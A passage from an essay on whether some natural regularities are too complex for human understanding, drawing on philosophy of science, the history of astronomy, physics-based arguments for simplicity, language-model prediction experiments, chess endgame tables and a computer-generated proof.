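4. So there are truths about nature that no human can understand.
5. Some of these truths are stable, useful patterns that machines can learn.

Nobody disputes the first premise. The second picks out one of many differences between dogs and humans. Dogs also lack language, writing, arithmetic and laboratories, and a human without any of these wouldn't understand quantum mechanics either. If dogs fail because they lack language, their failure is weak evidence about a species that has it. A review on Fourmilab of David Deutsch's work makes this argument and describes the emergence of the human brain as a "phase transition".

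The third premise is true, and Scientific American's *Is David Deutsch's Vision of Endless Understanding Delusional?* relies heavily on it. But the fourth statement follows only if every brain with such a history has limits that no training or tool can remove. Vlerick (2017), in *How Our Biology Constrains Our Science*, complains that philosophers often infer from biological constraints, without justification, that our minds are closed to some truths. The fifth statement doesn't follow from the fourth, because nothing about the dog suggests that the truths we are missing are long, stable or learnable from data.

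Wolpert (2022), in *What can we know about that which we cannot even imagine?*, makes a statistical argument from the comparison between humans and other species. Every other species that has ever lived lacks some ability that it would need to understand physical reality fully. By Laplace's rule of succession, if n cases have all turned out the same way, the chance that the next one will too is (n + 1)/(n + 2). With a billion earlier species, the chance that humans are an exception is about one in a billion. Wolpert admits that this is crude. The rule treats all species, including humans, as if they were drawn at random from the same population. Since no other species can write, the same calculation would also imply that humans almost certainly cannot.

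### Universal explainers

The physicist David Deutsch claims in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011) that people can explain anything that can be explained. The sympathetic essay *David Deutsch Eats Rationalism* bases this on the Church–Turing thesis, which holds that a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory. Deutsch's followers add that such a computer can simulate whatever a physical object does. A person with pencil and paper can follow any program step by step, so on this view only speed and memory limit what people can work out, and people can always add more of both.

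It is doubtful that being able to carry out a computation is enough to understand it. In a LessWrong discussion, *David Deutsch on Universal Explainers and AI*, one commenter remarks that a kindergarten child could learn the symbol manipulations behind every computer operation and have no idea why he was doing any of them. Human speed is also a serious limit. A simple network with a billion parameters needs roughly a billion multiplications to make one prediction. A person doing them by hand at ten seconds each, without sleep, would need more than 300 years.

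Chomsky replies to Deutsch that something infinite can still have limits, since English has infinitely many sentences and none of them is Greek. This reply fails if explanations are just computations, because a universal computer can run a translation of any program written for another machine. It works if understanding takes more than computation, as the kindergarten example suggests. Another commenter in the same discussion points out that it is hard to confirm that humans are universal explainers, because we couldn't think of an idea that was beyond us.

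Smith's claim could be true even if Deutsch is right. Physics Today's review of *The Beginning of Infinity* describes good explanations as hard to alter without spoiling them. A network's parameters don't meet that standard, since Breiman's small network reached 32 distinct solutions with about equal error. Deutsch could therefore grant that a network predicts well, deny that it contains an explanation, and still hold that people can explain everything explicable. In the example of the million pushes, he could count the rule of addition, but not the list, as the explanation.

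### Bare brains and scaffolded brains

Boudry, Vlerick and Edis (2020), in *The end of science?*, argue that Chomsky, McGinn and their allies conflate several limits on human understanding. People have *representational access* to a part of the world if they can develop an accurate theory of it. They have *imaginative understanding* if they also grasp the theory intuitively. Mathematicians can count the faces of a tesseract, the four-dimensional version of a cube, though probably none of them can picture one. McGinn writes that the correct theory of consciousness is inaccessible to us, but Boudry and colleagues note that much of his evidence is that we find the subject bewildering. Quantum mechanics is bewildering too, yet it is an extremely accurate theory.

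Limits can also be hard or soft. A hard limit would stop progress, while a soft one would make each step harder than the last but never impossible. Boudry and colleagues think science is more likely to meet soft limits. Physics students at first have to trust the mathematics of quantum mechanics and calculate even trivial results, but experts often know roughly what to expect before they calculate, so imaginative understanding can grow with practice.

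Their third distinction is between bare brains and brains scaffolded by tools and other people. No scientist could model the climate without mathematics and computers, but scientists have both. Probably no physicist knows every detail behind the discovery of the Higgs boson, but physicists know them collectively. Boudry and colleagues imagine alien anthropologists who visited 40,000 years ago and concluded from our brains that we would never understand curved space-time. The aliens would have been wrong, although our brains have hardly changed since.

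Boudry and colleagues say the pessimist must prove that no possible combination of mind-extending devices, including those nobody has invented yet, would bring us closer to a solution. McGinn would also need to know a good deal about consciousness to be sure that we can't understand it. It is fair to ask this of someone who says we will never understand something, but Smith says only that some patterns may be too complex for us. Boudry and colleagues allow a similar possibility when they write that eventually "no-one at all" might be able to grasp some scientific theories.

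### Whether a predicting machine is one of our tools

Chomsky mentions that people can sometimes duplicate the navigation of ants and bees with sophisticated instruments, but he still counts it among the feats that humans cannot perform. Boudry and colleagues include the instruments when they ask what humans can do. Suppose a network reliably predicts which alloys will crack, but nobody can restate what it has learned. Boudry and colleagues could say that humans equipped with such tools have representational access to the pattern, while Chomsky could call it a mystery for humans that a device can handle. They would agree about what the network predicts, who can use it and what nobody can explain, and would disagree only about whether "we" includes our instruments.

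Much of the wider dispute also depends on what counts as a tool. The Fourmilab review lists scientific instruments, computers and perhaps "our own intellectually transcendent" descendants among the tools with which humans could in principle explain everything. If such descendants count as tools, the claim that humans could explain everything is almost impossible to refute, and it is no longer about anyone now alive.

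Tools differ in how much they leave for people to do. X-ray film turns invisible rays into a picture that a doctor interprets, and a climate model works out the consequences of equations that people wrote. A trained network finds the pattern itself and may return only an answer. Jedlička (2026) writes in *Quo Vadis?* that a scientist using the most autonomous systems may do little more than set the goal, prompt the system and supervise it, which makes it hard to separate tools from collaborators and discoverers.

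A more useful question is which abilities a particular tool adds. A network helps people use a pattern, but they can state or understand the pattern only if the network also produces something they can read. For this reason, some researchers try to teach people what machines have found.

Adding colleagues only partly solves this problem. About 10,500 people could each memorise a hundred of the million pushes, add up their shares and predict every case correctly, but each person would know only a tiny part of the list.

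### Bigger brains and unthinkable thoughts

In *What If We Had Bigger Brains?* (2025), Wolfram expects that a bigger brain could hold more concepts and keep track of more things at once. Humans could fly helicopters, for instance, but could not fly quadcopters until digital controllers handled most of the control. He compares cats, which have roughly 100 million neurons and no grammar, with humans, who have perhaps 100 billion neurons and languages with about 30,000 common words. Artificial networks can contain millions of groupings that resemble concepts, most of which have no name in any human language.

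A bigger brain could exploit more of Wolfram's "pockets of reducibility", although no finite brain could find a shortcut through irreducible computation. The difference between bigger and smaller brains is then one of amount, as Smith's argument requires. But Wolfram leaves open whether a network's groupings are useful outside that network.

Wolpert suspects that there may be constructs basic to understanding reality that human brains can never form, just as a paramecium, which is a single cell, cannot conceive of a question, let alone answer one. Writing, mathematics and computers have greatly enlarged our ancestors' abilities, but he doubts that they have added wholly new ones. All human mathematics, like human language, consists of finite strings of symbols, and he finds it suspicious that this form should happen to suit reality.

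If Wolpert is right, today's learning machines have the same limits as people, since a trained network is also a finite string of symbols. Wolpert also describes hierarchies of imaginary computers, in which each level can consult an oracle that instantly answers questions too hard for the level below. Ordinary computers have no oracle, and programming cannot move them to a higher level, so they are on the same level as a person with enough paper and time.

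### Ideas that nobody happens to have

An idea may be missing from science because nobody has the right background to think of it. In *The Alien Space of Science*, Artiles, Weiss and colleagues (2026) tried to find such ideas in research on language models. They used a language model to break 16,068 papers into recurring building blocks, such as a training technique or a way of evaluating results. They then trained one model to score how well blocks fit together in a paper, and another to estimate whether any group of existing researchers was well placed to think of a combination. They looked for combinations that were coherent but unlikely to occur to anyone.

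To test the method, they used only papers from before 2025 and ranked all 1,143,135 possible combinations of three blocks. When ranked by coherence alone, the top 10,000 included 762 of the 2,424 combinations that appeared in 2025 papers, compared with about 21 expected by chance. Most of those 762 had appeared together before. The top 10,000 included 29 of the 1,411 entirely new combinations, compared with 12 expected by chance. Giving some weight to how unlikely researchers were to think of a combination raised the number of new ones to 40 but cut the total from 762 to 453.

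Artiles and colleagues write that such ideas may look obvious in hindsight, but a pattern too long to hold in mind would not look obvious even then. Their system can only recombine concepts already in the literature, and their test counted as successes only combinations that people published within a year. If machines come up with ideas that scientists missed, this may show that scientists have narrow habits, but it is weak evidence that there are ideas no scientist could follow.

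### Believing what nobody can follow

The philosopher of science Paul Humphreys introduced the usual definition of opacity in his work on computer simulation. *The Philosophical Novelty of Computer Simulation Methods* (2009) calls a process *epistemically opaque* to a person at a given time if the person does not know all the elements of the process that matter for knowledge. The process is *essentially* opaque if the person's nature makes it impossible to know them all. An engineer can inspect any single multiplication in a large network, but cannot follow a billion of them and see why they lead to the right answer. Both definitions describe the process rather than the pattern, which may be short even when the network is huge.

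If an opaque model performs well on held-out data, people have reason to trust its predictions, at least for similar cases. But someone who understood why the model worked would have a better chance of anticipating where it will fail.

Emily Sullivan argued in *Understanding from Machine Learning Models* (2022) that an opaque model can still help us understand the world. In her view, the main obstacle is "link uncertainty", a lack of evidence connecting the model to the thing it is about. Doctors already have plenty of evidence that the look of a mole is related to skin cancer, so a network that classifies moles can add to their understanding. This helps less with the patterns Smith has in mind, because there may be very little other evidence about a pattern that nobody had noticed before a machine found it.

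Eamon Duede argued in *Deep Learning Opacity in Scientific Discovery* (2023) that a network's opacity matters when scientists treat its output as a finding, because they cannot examine how the network reached it. He thought opacity does no harm if they instead treat the output as a hint and test the resulting hypothesis by ordinary means. Mathematicians have used a network in this way to guess a relation between properties of knots, and then proved it. But this requires a hypothesis that someone can state, and when a pattern is too long to state, people can rely only on the model's record of success.

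In *Why and How to Do Science When AI Is Better at It*, Heidari and Mohseni (2026) argue that such a record is not enough for science. They assume that AI will outperform human researchers, and they imagine an oracle that answers every question correctly but never explains why. They write that people should use the oracle's answers, but that one indispensable aim of science is durable, collective *human* understanding. This requires members of the scientific community to be able to explain scientific claims, challenge them and pass these abilities on. A machine-checked proof can fall short of this aim, because people can be certain that the proof is correct without knowing why the theorem is true.

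Heidari and Mohseni argue that understanding is valuable in itself, that it lets people notice and correct failures, and that a society cannot really govern what it doesn't understand. They concede that the second argument would carry less weight if people could independently confirm that AI systems were reliable and shared their aims. They also answer the objection that insisting on understanding could delay cures. Doctors, they say, may use a treatment that has passed clinical trials while others work out why it works, as doctors did with general anaesthesia for more than a century.

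They propose that papers label AI-found results as "verified" or "understood", and that funders pay for work to turn verified results into understood ones. These labels would also help in judging Smith's claim. A verified result would be little evidence of a pattern too complex for people to grasp if nobody had tried to explain it, but it would be some evidence if years of well-funded effort had failed to explain it.

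## What the history of science shows about simple laws

A pattern can go unexplained for years and still have a short explanation. Astronomers relied on Ptolemy's account of the planets for more than 1,400 years before Johannes Kepler replaced it with three short laws. Ptolemy also tabulated how far light bends when it enters water, and a seventeenth-century formula with one constant made his tables unnecessary. In 1885 Johann Balmer found a formula, again with one constant, for wavelengths of hydrogen light that spectroscopists had until then simply listed. These cases are evidence that the patterns that look intricate today also have short laws, but only to the extent that the cases are representative.

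### From Ptolemy to Newton

Seen from the Earth, planets sometimes stop and go backwards. Ptolemy, who worked in Alexandria in the second century, explained this with a model in which each planet moved around a small circle, the epicycle, whose centre moved around a larger one, the deferent. To account for the planets' uneven speeds, he placed the Earth slightly to one side of the deferent's centre and had the epicycle's centre move at a steady rate as seen from the equant, a point equally far from the centre on the other side.

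Ptolemy's model worked because one of its two circles stands for the planet's real orbit and the other for the Earth's. *Ptolemy's Model of the Solar System* (Fitzpatrick, 2010) describes it as a version of Kepler's model that is accurate to first order in the eccentricity, which measures how far an orbit departs from a circle centred on the Sun.

The historian Owen Gingerich counted 15 circles in Ptolemy's system for motion along the zodiac, and 18 in that of Copernicus, who put the Sun at the centre in 1543. Diagonal Argument's *From Kepler to Ptolemy 14* (2025) quotes this count and calls it a myth that astronomers kept adding circles until the system collapsed, with Ptolemy needing 80 and Copernicus 34. Popular histories often repeat that story.

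Counting adjustable numbers is more informative than counting circles. The tally below covers the directions of the Sun and the five planets known to Ptolemy. It leaves out the Moon, motion north and south of the Sun's path, and an extra mechanism for Mercury.

| Scheme | Adjustable numbers | Where they come from |
|---|---|---|
| Ptolemy | 39 | seven for each planet, four for the Sun |
| Off-centre circles around the Sun | 29 | five for each planet, four for the Earth |
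| Kepler | 24 | as above, but the size of an orbit fixes its period |
| Newton | 24 | a position and velocity for each of six planets |

Ptolemy's seven numbers for each planet are the relative size of the epicycle, the size and direction of the off-centre shift, and a speed and starting position for each of the two circles. Ten of his 39 numbers are redundant, because one circle in every planet's pair keeps pace with the Sun. Ptolemy had no explanation for this. If the planets and the Earth all go around the Sun, that circle is the Earth's orbit. According to *Optimizing the Ptolemaic Model of Planetary and Solar Motion* (Rushkin, 2015), this coincidence led Copernicus to his system.

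Kepler's first law is that each planet's orbit is an ellipse with the Sun at one focus. His second is that the line from the Sun to a planet sweeps out equal areas in equal times. His third is T² = a³, where T is the planet's orbital period in years and a is the average of its nearest and farthest distances from the Sun, in units of the Earth's average.

Ptolemy's numbers already satisfied Kepler's third law approximately. Rushkin converted Ptolemy's circles into orbits around the Sun and found that Mars has an orbital radius a of 1.519 and a period T of 1.881, relative to Earth's, which makes T²/a³ about 1.01. The ratio is 0.99 for Jupiter, 1.02 for Venus and about 1.10 for Mercury and Saturn. Ptolemy could not have noticed this, because he measured only directions and had no way to compare the size of one planet's deferent with another's. A simple regularity can therefore go unnoticed in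 a model that predicts well because the people using it have the wrong variables.

Newton derived all three of Kepler's laws from a single force that weakens with the square of the distance. His theory needed no fewer numbers to describe the six known planets, but it also applied to bodies whose orbits nobody had yet fitted. Edmond Halley used it to predict that the comet of 1682 would return around the end of 1758, and it did. In 1846 Urbain Le Verrier used irregularities in the motion of Uranus to calculate where an unknown planet should be, and observers found Neptune within a degree of that position. Nobody could have predicted the comet's return or Neptune's position by adjusting the 39 numbers in Ptolemy's model, because each number described a body that astronomers had already watched for years.

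Ptolemy's scheme also broke down outside the conditions it was fitted to. Its Moon model gave fairly good directions but implied that the Moon's apparent size roughly doubles and halves every month, which does not happen. *A Historical Method Approach to Teaching Kepler's 2nd law* (2020) gives the equant's error for Mars as 30 arcminutes, or half a degree, while Tycho Brahe's observations were accurate to 2 arcminutes. For a hypothetical planet with an eccentricity of 0.45, the error exceeds ten degrees.

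Better parameters would have hidden some of these problems. Ptolemy put the Earth and the equant at equal distances from the centre. Rushkin shows that distances in the ratio 5 to 3 would have made the model accurate to second order in the orbit's eccentricity, and suggests that this might have delayed Kepler's ellipses by some decades. A model's high accuracy on familiar cases is therefore weak evidence that no shorter law exists.

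### A record of what people could find

The mathematician Richard Hamming, in *The Unreasonable Effectiveness of Mathematics* (1980), retold Arthur Eddington's story of men who fished with a net and concluded from their catch that fish in the sea had a minimum size. Similarly, if people can only recognise short laws, their textbooks will contain only short laws, even if nature also has longer ones.

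Suppose a share s of nature's regularities are short, and scientists have a chance p of finding any given short one and a chance q of finding any given long one. The short share of the known regularities is then

s·p / (s·p + (1 − s)·q)

If people could discover only short regularities, every known regularity would be short, and the historical record would give us no information about what share of nature's regularities are short. If people instead discovered 50% of the short regularities and 0.1% of the long ones, 98% of the known ones would be short even if only a tenth of nature's regularities were.

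Selection doesn't fully explain the record, however. Eugene Wigner pointed out in a 1960 essay that the laws physicists formulate from crude experience often give "an amazingly accurate description of a large class of phenomena". Newton, for example, could check his law of gravity only to about 4%, but later astronomers found it accurate to better than a ten-thousandth of a percent. The limits of the human mind might explain why Newton chose a short law, but not why that law still held when measurements became tens of thousands of times more precise.

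But Wigner also stressed that the laws of nature cover only a small part of what we know about the world. Physicists put the rest into "initial conditions", for which they have no law. Newton's theory, for example, treats the sizes of the planets' orbits as initial conditions. Kepler had tried to derive them from a nest of regular solids, such as the cube and the tetrahedron, and failed. Histories that leave out such failures make short laws look more common than they are.

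Researchers could get better evidence by listing phenomena before anyone knows which of them have short laws, then counting the failures as well as the successes. They could also give trained machines the same data that people used to find the best short laws, and compare the machines' predictions on new cases with those of the laws. If the short laws had captured all of the pattern, the machines would predict no better. If people had merely missed the long patterns, the machines should often predict much better, including in subjects that already have respectable formulas. Such machines raise q above zero, so discoveries made with them are more informative about s than those from the first few centuries of physics.

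### Physical reasons to expect simplicity

Some physicists argue that nature really is simple, for reasons independent of human minds. In *Why does deep and cheap learning work so well?*, Lin, Tegmark and Rolnick (2016) ask how neural networks with only thousands or millions of parameters can recognise cats in photographs. A black-and-white photograph with a million pixels, each in one of 256 shades, has 256^1,000,000 possible versions, so nobody could store a table giving the probability that each one shows a cat. Lin and colleagues attribute part of the networks' success to the physics behind the data.

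Their example is a microphone that records air pressure at n moments. They describe the probability p of a whole recording through the quantity H = −ln p, written as a sum of terms that multiply one or more of the readings together. With no restrictions, the sum has infinitely many coefficients. Three assumptions reduce the number:

- If no term multiplies more than two readings, (n + 1)(n + 2)/2 coefficients remain.
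- If only neighbouring readings interact, which is called locality, about 2n remain.
- If the same rule holds at every moment, which is a symmetry, 3 remain.

For a thousand readings, the count falls from infinity to 501,501, then to 2,000, then to 3. The fundamental equations of particle physics satisfy similar restrictions. Their terms multiply at most four quantities, and they have 32 adjustable constants in all.

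In *Why is AI hard and Physics simple?*, the physicist Daniel Roberts gives a more general count of the numbers a theory needs. If any subset of N parts may interact in its own way, the theory needs about 2^N numbers, and measuring them takes nearly as many experiments as the theory could ever predict. If each interaction involves at most k parts, the count falls to about N^k. Locality, which means that only nearby parts interact, reduces it to a multiple of N. If symmetry also makes the interactions the same everywhere, the count no longer grows with N.

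Roberts's explanation also partly supports the selection argument. People are local objects who do local experiments, and measurements that correlate enormous numbers of distant particles would look like noise to them. He concludes that it is unsurprising that their theories predict the results of local experiments.

It is unclear how far the simplicity of the fundamental laws carries over to the patterns that scientists and companies want to predict. Lin and colleagues acknowledge that when a simple law generates data but an observer records only some of the variables, the pattern among those variables will generally be complicated. Medical records and market prices are incomplete in this way. *DNNs, Dataset Statistics, and Correlation Functions* (2025) makes the related objection that the functions worth explaining are those that recognise objects the size of dogs from inputs the size of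 pixels. Even if the physics of light falling on a dog is local and simple, there may be no simple formula connecting the pixels to the word "dog".

### Details that stop mattering

Another argument is that most details cease to matter when people observe a system from far enough away. Machta, Chachra and colleagues (2013), in *Parameter Space Compression Underlies Emergent Theories and Predictive Models*, studied particles that hop along a line. Seven numbers give the chances that a particle stays put or moves up to three places left or right in one step. The researchers measured how easily an observer could detect a small change in these numbers, using

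ds² = Σ g_μν dθ_μ dθ_ν

where the dθ are the changes in the parameters, g is a table of sensitivities called the Fisher information matrix, and a larger ds makes the change easier to detect.

After one step, all seven parameters matter equally. After many steps, only a few combinations matter much: the rate at which particles appear or vanish, their average drift, and how fast they spread. The other details fade because the steps average out. For example, the lopsidedness of the distribution after t steps shrinks in proportion to 1/√t. This is why people can predict how ink spreads in water without knowing the shape of a water molecule.

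Machta and colleagues call the few important combinations "stiff" and the rest "sloppy". They found the same hierarchy in a model of magnetism, a model of signalling inside cells and a neural network. In such models some combinations matter so little that measuring them would take ten billion times as much data as measuring the stiffest one. *Information geometry of multiparameter models* (Quinn, Abbott and colleagues, 2021) reviews later work, including a proof that one widely used class of models must have this hierarchy if its predictions vary smoothly enough. It also describes a method that removes sloppy combinations one at a time and has arrived at the same simplified models as experienced scientists.

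These findings are another reason not to judge a pattern's complexity by the size of the model that learned it. But they don't cover every kind of pattern. Machta and colleagues found no such hierarchy when they observed their systems in microscopic detail. The proof assumes smooth predictions, but changing one word can reverse a sentence's meaning. In the earlier example of the million pushes, every push matters equally, so discarding most of them would reduce accuracy.

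### Simple outputs from random inputs

Dingle, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Input–output maps are strongly biased towards simple outputs*, consider processes that turn inputs into outputs, such as the folding of an RNA molecule, whose sequence of chemical letters determines its shape. If someone feeds in random inputs, the probability of getting a particular output x has an approximate ceiling:

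P(x) ≲ 2^(−a·K̃(x) − b)

The researchers estimated the output's Kolmogorov complexity, K̃(x), with a file-compression method. The constants a and b depend on the process. If a is 1, each additional bit of complexity halves the ceiling, and ten bits lower it about a thousandfold.

Anyone who knows the process can calculate each output's probability P and use it to encode that output in about −log₂ P bits. This gives common outputs short descriptions, so an output without one must be rare.

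Half of all RNA sequences 55 letters long fold into fewer than 0.1% of the possible shapes, and these common shapes are simple. Dingle and colleagues found the same bias toward simplicity in a model of the body clock, a model of financial trading and a set of rules for drawing plants. *Bounding phenotype transition probabilities via conditional complexity* gives protein structures and deep neural networks as further examples. However, *Exploring Simplicity Bias in 1D Dynamical Systems* notes that researchers have not yet determined which systems show the bias.

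This result gives a good reason to expect simple shapes but a much weaker one to expect simple laws, because it depends on the assumption that the process itself is simple. When Dingle and colleagues used a process defined by a random 32-by-32 grid of numbers, some outputs were still far more common than others, but the common ones were no longer simple. The ceiling also applies to each output separately, so complex outputs may be so numerous that most random inputs produce one.

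### Working back from data to laws

Even if nature follows short laws, people may be unable to find them. Cubitt, Eisert and Wolf (2010), in *Extracting dynamical equations from experimental data is NP-hard*, imagined an experimenter who knows exactly how a system changes over a certain period. A matrix E, a square table of numbers, turns any starting state into the final state. The experimenter wants to find the law, another matrix L that gives the rate of change at each instant, where E = e^L.

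To recover L, the experimenter must take a logarithm of E. But a matrix like E can have infinitely many logarithms, much as a clock hand that ends where it began may have gone around any number of times. Most of these logarithms are not possible laws because, for example, they would lead to negative probabilities. To find one that is physically possible, the experimenter must choose a whole number of turns for each of several parts of the matrix.

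Cubitt and colleagues proved that finding a system's law from data is NP-hard by showing that a known type of logic puzzle can be rewritten as this problem. An efficient method for finding the law would also efficiently solve every problem whose answers are easy to check, so no such method exists unless P = NP. This holds for both classical and quantum systems, however much data the experimenter collects. The researchers also found a method that always works, but it is practical only for systems with few parts.

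They ended by asking why the systems physicists meet in practice seem so much easier, and whether some physical principle rules out the hard ones. In 2012, Tom Siegfried suggested in Science News' *Computers' inability to find physical laws is a clue to math's relationship to reality* that people, rather than nature, might be special. That is unlikely, because the theorem rules out only an efficient method that works for every system, so people and computers could both succeed on many easy ones. Physicists also choose what to study, and they have often chosen small, isolated systems.

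The theorem implies that prediction doesn't require discovering the law, since an experimenter who has E can already predict every measurement at the end of the period without knowing L. A trained machine might similarly learn a useful map from inputs to outcomes even though neither people nor machines can find the short law behind it. Its success would then be evidence that the law is hard to find, but could easily be mistaken for evidence that the regularity is highly complex.

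### Living things as records of accidents

David Krakauer of the Santa Fe Institute, which studies complex systems, argues that the history of physics is a poor guide to biology, anthropology and economics. In *Unifying complexity science and machine learning* (2023), he calls the unreasonable ineffectiveness of mathematics in these subjects a "Wigner reversal". Few of their theories are both short and as precise as those of physics.

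Krakauer's explanation is that adaptive systems store their past. Physics allows many genomes and many languages. Evolution or culture settles on one, often by accident, and later developments build on it. Physicists call this symmetry breaking, because possibilities that were once equivalent no longer are. A genome obeys the laws of chemistry, but nobody could work out its sequence from those laws, just as nobody could work out the moves of a particular chess game from the rules.

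A simple process can still produce these long records. Natural selection works the same way in bacteria and mammals, and reinforcement learning, which trains a machine by rewarding successful behaviour, can produce both small models and very large ones. Krakauer calls this preference for simple processes over simple results "Meta-Ockham". His argument fills the main gap in Smith's claim by giving a reason why long, stable patterns should be common in some parts of nature and rare in others.

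People may still be able to summarise those patterns. Biology has some short laws, such as Mendel's ratios for inherited traits, and Krakauer himself expects large trained models to contain compact structures that scientists could extract. Researchers trained one network only on lists of legal moves in the board game Othello, and it formed an internal representation of the board, which may be such a structure. *Large Language Models and Emergence* (2025) cautions that there was only weak evidence that the network used this representation to predict moves.

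### Language as the strongest case

Language is the best historical example of long models succeeding where short ones failed. In 1954, researchers from Georgetown University and IBM used six rules and 250 words to translate some sixty Russian sentences into English, and they expected to solve the general problem within a few years. Programmers and linguists wrote rules for decades afterwards, but none of their systems handled ordinary language well. Large networks trained on text eventually did. Roberts says that the transformer, the network design behind today's language models, arguably made much of the specialists' expertise obsolete, and that model size and the amount of data mattered most.

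The contest was uneven because the networks learned from far more text than any rule-writer could read, and nobody has shown that a short theory fitted to the same text would do badly. Vardanian, who works on AI infrastructure, compares language models to epicycles and suspects that a more compact theory will replace them. His history repeats the myth of the dozens of circles, and the comparison is also strained by the difference in scale. Ptolemy's scheme had 39 adjustable numbers and Kepler's had 24, while a large language model has hundreds of billions. Vardanian's theory would need a far larger reduction than any in the history of astronomy.

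Language is an odd example of a pattern beyond human reach, because every speaker uses it without being able to state it fully, much as people recognize familiar faces without being able to say exactly how. Human brains produce language, so its patterns must be ones that human brains can handle. The patterns in alloys and storms don't have to meet that condition, so the success of language models is only indirect evidence about those patterns.

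Text might still contain patterns that its readers miss. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022) tested this in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*. They had 60 people read random passages from the web and guess each next token, a word or piece of a word, before seeing it. The participants got 29% of 18,530 guesses right. GPT-3, a 2020 model with 175 billion parameters, scored 56% on the same material, and a network with only 125 million parameters beat every participant. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took about five hours, and still scored between 26% and 32%.

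Guessing pieces of words is unnatural for people. When the researchers counted only tokens that were whole words, 62% of the total, the gap between the players and the models narrowed considerably. This may be because the players had trouble with word fragments, or because the filter removed many rare names, which the models predict better.

The researchers also showed 54 participants pairs of possible next tokens, asked how likely one was compared with the other, and estimated how well the participants' probabilities matched real text. The participants did worse than a model with 117 million parameters, although they could choose from only 11 levels of confidence and some found the scoring hard to understand.

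People wrote more coherently than these small models, even though the models were better at prediction. Shlegeris and colleagues explain that a writer needs only one sensible continuation, while a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones and may need more factual knowledge than a person can remember. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also warns that the models may predict better because they have more general knowledge.

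If so, much of the gap consists of separate facts that a person could look up, such as how often a certain surname follows a certain first name. The players had no search engine or table of word frequencies, so the experiment measured only what people can do unaided. Finding out how much of the gap comes from intricate patterns would require repeating the experiment with players who could use both tools.

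## Games, proofs and ciphers, where the answer can be checked

The answers to chess endings, mathematical theorems and ciphers follow from fixed rules, which leaves no irreducible error. In a word-guessing game, it is hard to tell how much of the error is noise, because nobody knows how well a perfect predictor would do on ordinary text. People can also check answers to rule-based puzzles against the rules instead of against collected data, so a shortcut can't explain success. But people invented most of these puzzles, so they are better evidence about what people can miss than about what nature contains.

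### Chess endings solved backwards

An endgame table lists every arrangement of a few chess pieces together with the result of perfect play. Programmers build it backwards. The computer first finds every position in which the player to move is in checkmate, and marks it as lost. Any position from which a player can move to one of these is a win. A position is a loss if every legal move gives the opponent a won position. The computer repeats these two steps until it finds no new wins or losses, and whatever remains is a draw. It can also record d, the number of single moves until checkmate:

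won position: d = 1 + the smallest d among the lost positions the player can leave the opponent in

lost position: d = 1 + the largest d among all the positions the player can move to

Chess players count one move by each side as a single move, so their figures are about half of d.

Four pieces on 64 squares have 64⁴, or about 17 million, arrangements before the programmer removes illegal and mirror-image ones. With seven pieces there are about 424 trillion positions, and the compact Syzygy tables cover them in some 18 terabytes, about a third of a bit per position. No one could memorise that much data, but a short program containing the rules of chess and the backward search can generate it, so the tables have a low Kolmogorov complexity. Only someone without the time to run the program, such as a player at the board, would need the stored tables.

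In the late 1970s Ken Thompson, a computer scientist at Bell Labs, built a table of perfect play for the chess ending of queen against rook. Textbooks treated this ending as a routine win for the queen. Walter Browne, a grandmaster and US champion, played the queen against Thompson's table, from a position where perfect play wins the rook or gives checkmate in 31 moves. A player can claim a draw after 50 moves without a capture or a pawn move, and after 45 moves Browne saw that he would not win in time. The computer had defended with moves that masters thought were wrong, such as moving the rook far away from its king.

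Browne studied the ending and tried again later that month, from a different position. This time he captured the rook on the fiftieth move.

After a few weeks of study, therefore, an expert could use a pattern that he and the textbooks had missed, though he had no moves to spare. Other endings were harder. Thompson's later tables showed that two bishops normally beat a lone knight, in at most 66 moves, although players had believed for more than a century that one defensive set-up held the draw. John Roycroft, an authority on chess endings, spent months studying this one with the computer's data and then played it against the computer, as he described in *Expert against Oracle* (1988). He made progress but did not master the ending. The grandmaster John Nunn had more success in the 1990s, when he worked through many of the five-piece tables and turned much of what he found into advice for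 players.

No one has yet been able to make sense of the longest wins. In 1991 Lewis Stiller found a position in which a rook and a knight need 243 moves to force a decisive capture or checkmate against two knights, and the longest forced checkmate in the seven-piece tables takes 549 moves. A chess player's plan is a short series of goals that the player can recognise along the way. In these wins the pieces make no visible progress for hundreds of moves, although every move brings the end one step closer. The Dutch chess writer Tim Krabbé remarked that a grandmaster would be no better at such endings than someone who had learned the game yesterday.

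*The Industrialization of Research* (Jeannot, 2026) warns that people may come to rely on scientific theories the way they rely on chess programs such as AlphaZero, which learned by playing against itself. Even the strongest grandmasters cannot always explain the programs' moves, though they have learned some new ideas from AlphaZero. People trust the moves because the programs win. The endgame tables are a purer example than the playing programs, since their moves are provably the best.

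The long wins may still have a plan. Few people have looked for one, and a rule can be unreadable only because of how it is arranged. In the early 1980s Ross Quinlan's learning program produced a decision tree that correctly classified certain positions with a rook against a knight, but chess experts could not follow it. Alen Shapiro then worked on another ending, a pawn against a rook, with an expert who first divided it into smaller questions that players have names for. The program learned a small tree for each question, and the result was accurate and readable.

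The long wins might also be like the random table in the earlier example, with a million unrelated facts and no pattern to learn. To test this, researchers could fit short and long models to half of the positions in an ending and compare how well they predict the other half. Because the answers contain no noise, a large advantage for the long models would be unusually clear evidence of a highly complex regularity.

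### A proof that fills 200 terabytes

In mathematics, a statement is usually short, but the reason it is true may be too long to grasp. The numbers 3, 4 and 5 form a Pythagorean triple because 3² + 4² = 5². The Boolean Pythagorean triples problem is whether one can colour every whole number red or blue so that no such triple is all one colour. Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek solved it in 2016 by showing that such a colouring exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for those from 1 to 7,825.

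A computer can check the first half of the answer in a moment by running through a list of 7,824 colours. Proving the second half requires ruling out about 10^2,355 colourings. Heule and colleagues turned the problem into a logical formula with one true-or-false variable for each number and two conditions for each triple, that at least one member is red and that at least one is blue. They used symmetries to remove many cases and split the rest into about a million smaller problems, which 800 processors solved in about two days. The proof took up 200 terabytes, and a separate program checked it.

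Anyone can follow the method and any single step, but the proof doesn't explain why the limit is 7,825 rather than some other number. There may be no reason beyond how the triples happen to overlap. Nobody has proved that a short proof is impossible, so 200 terabytes is only an upper limit on how complicated the explanation has to be.

### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

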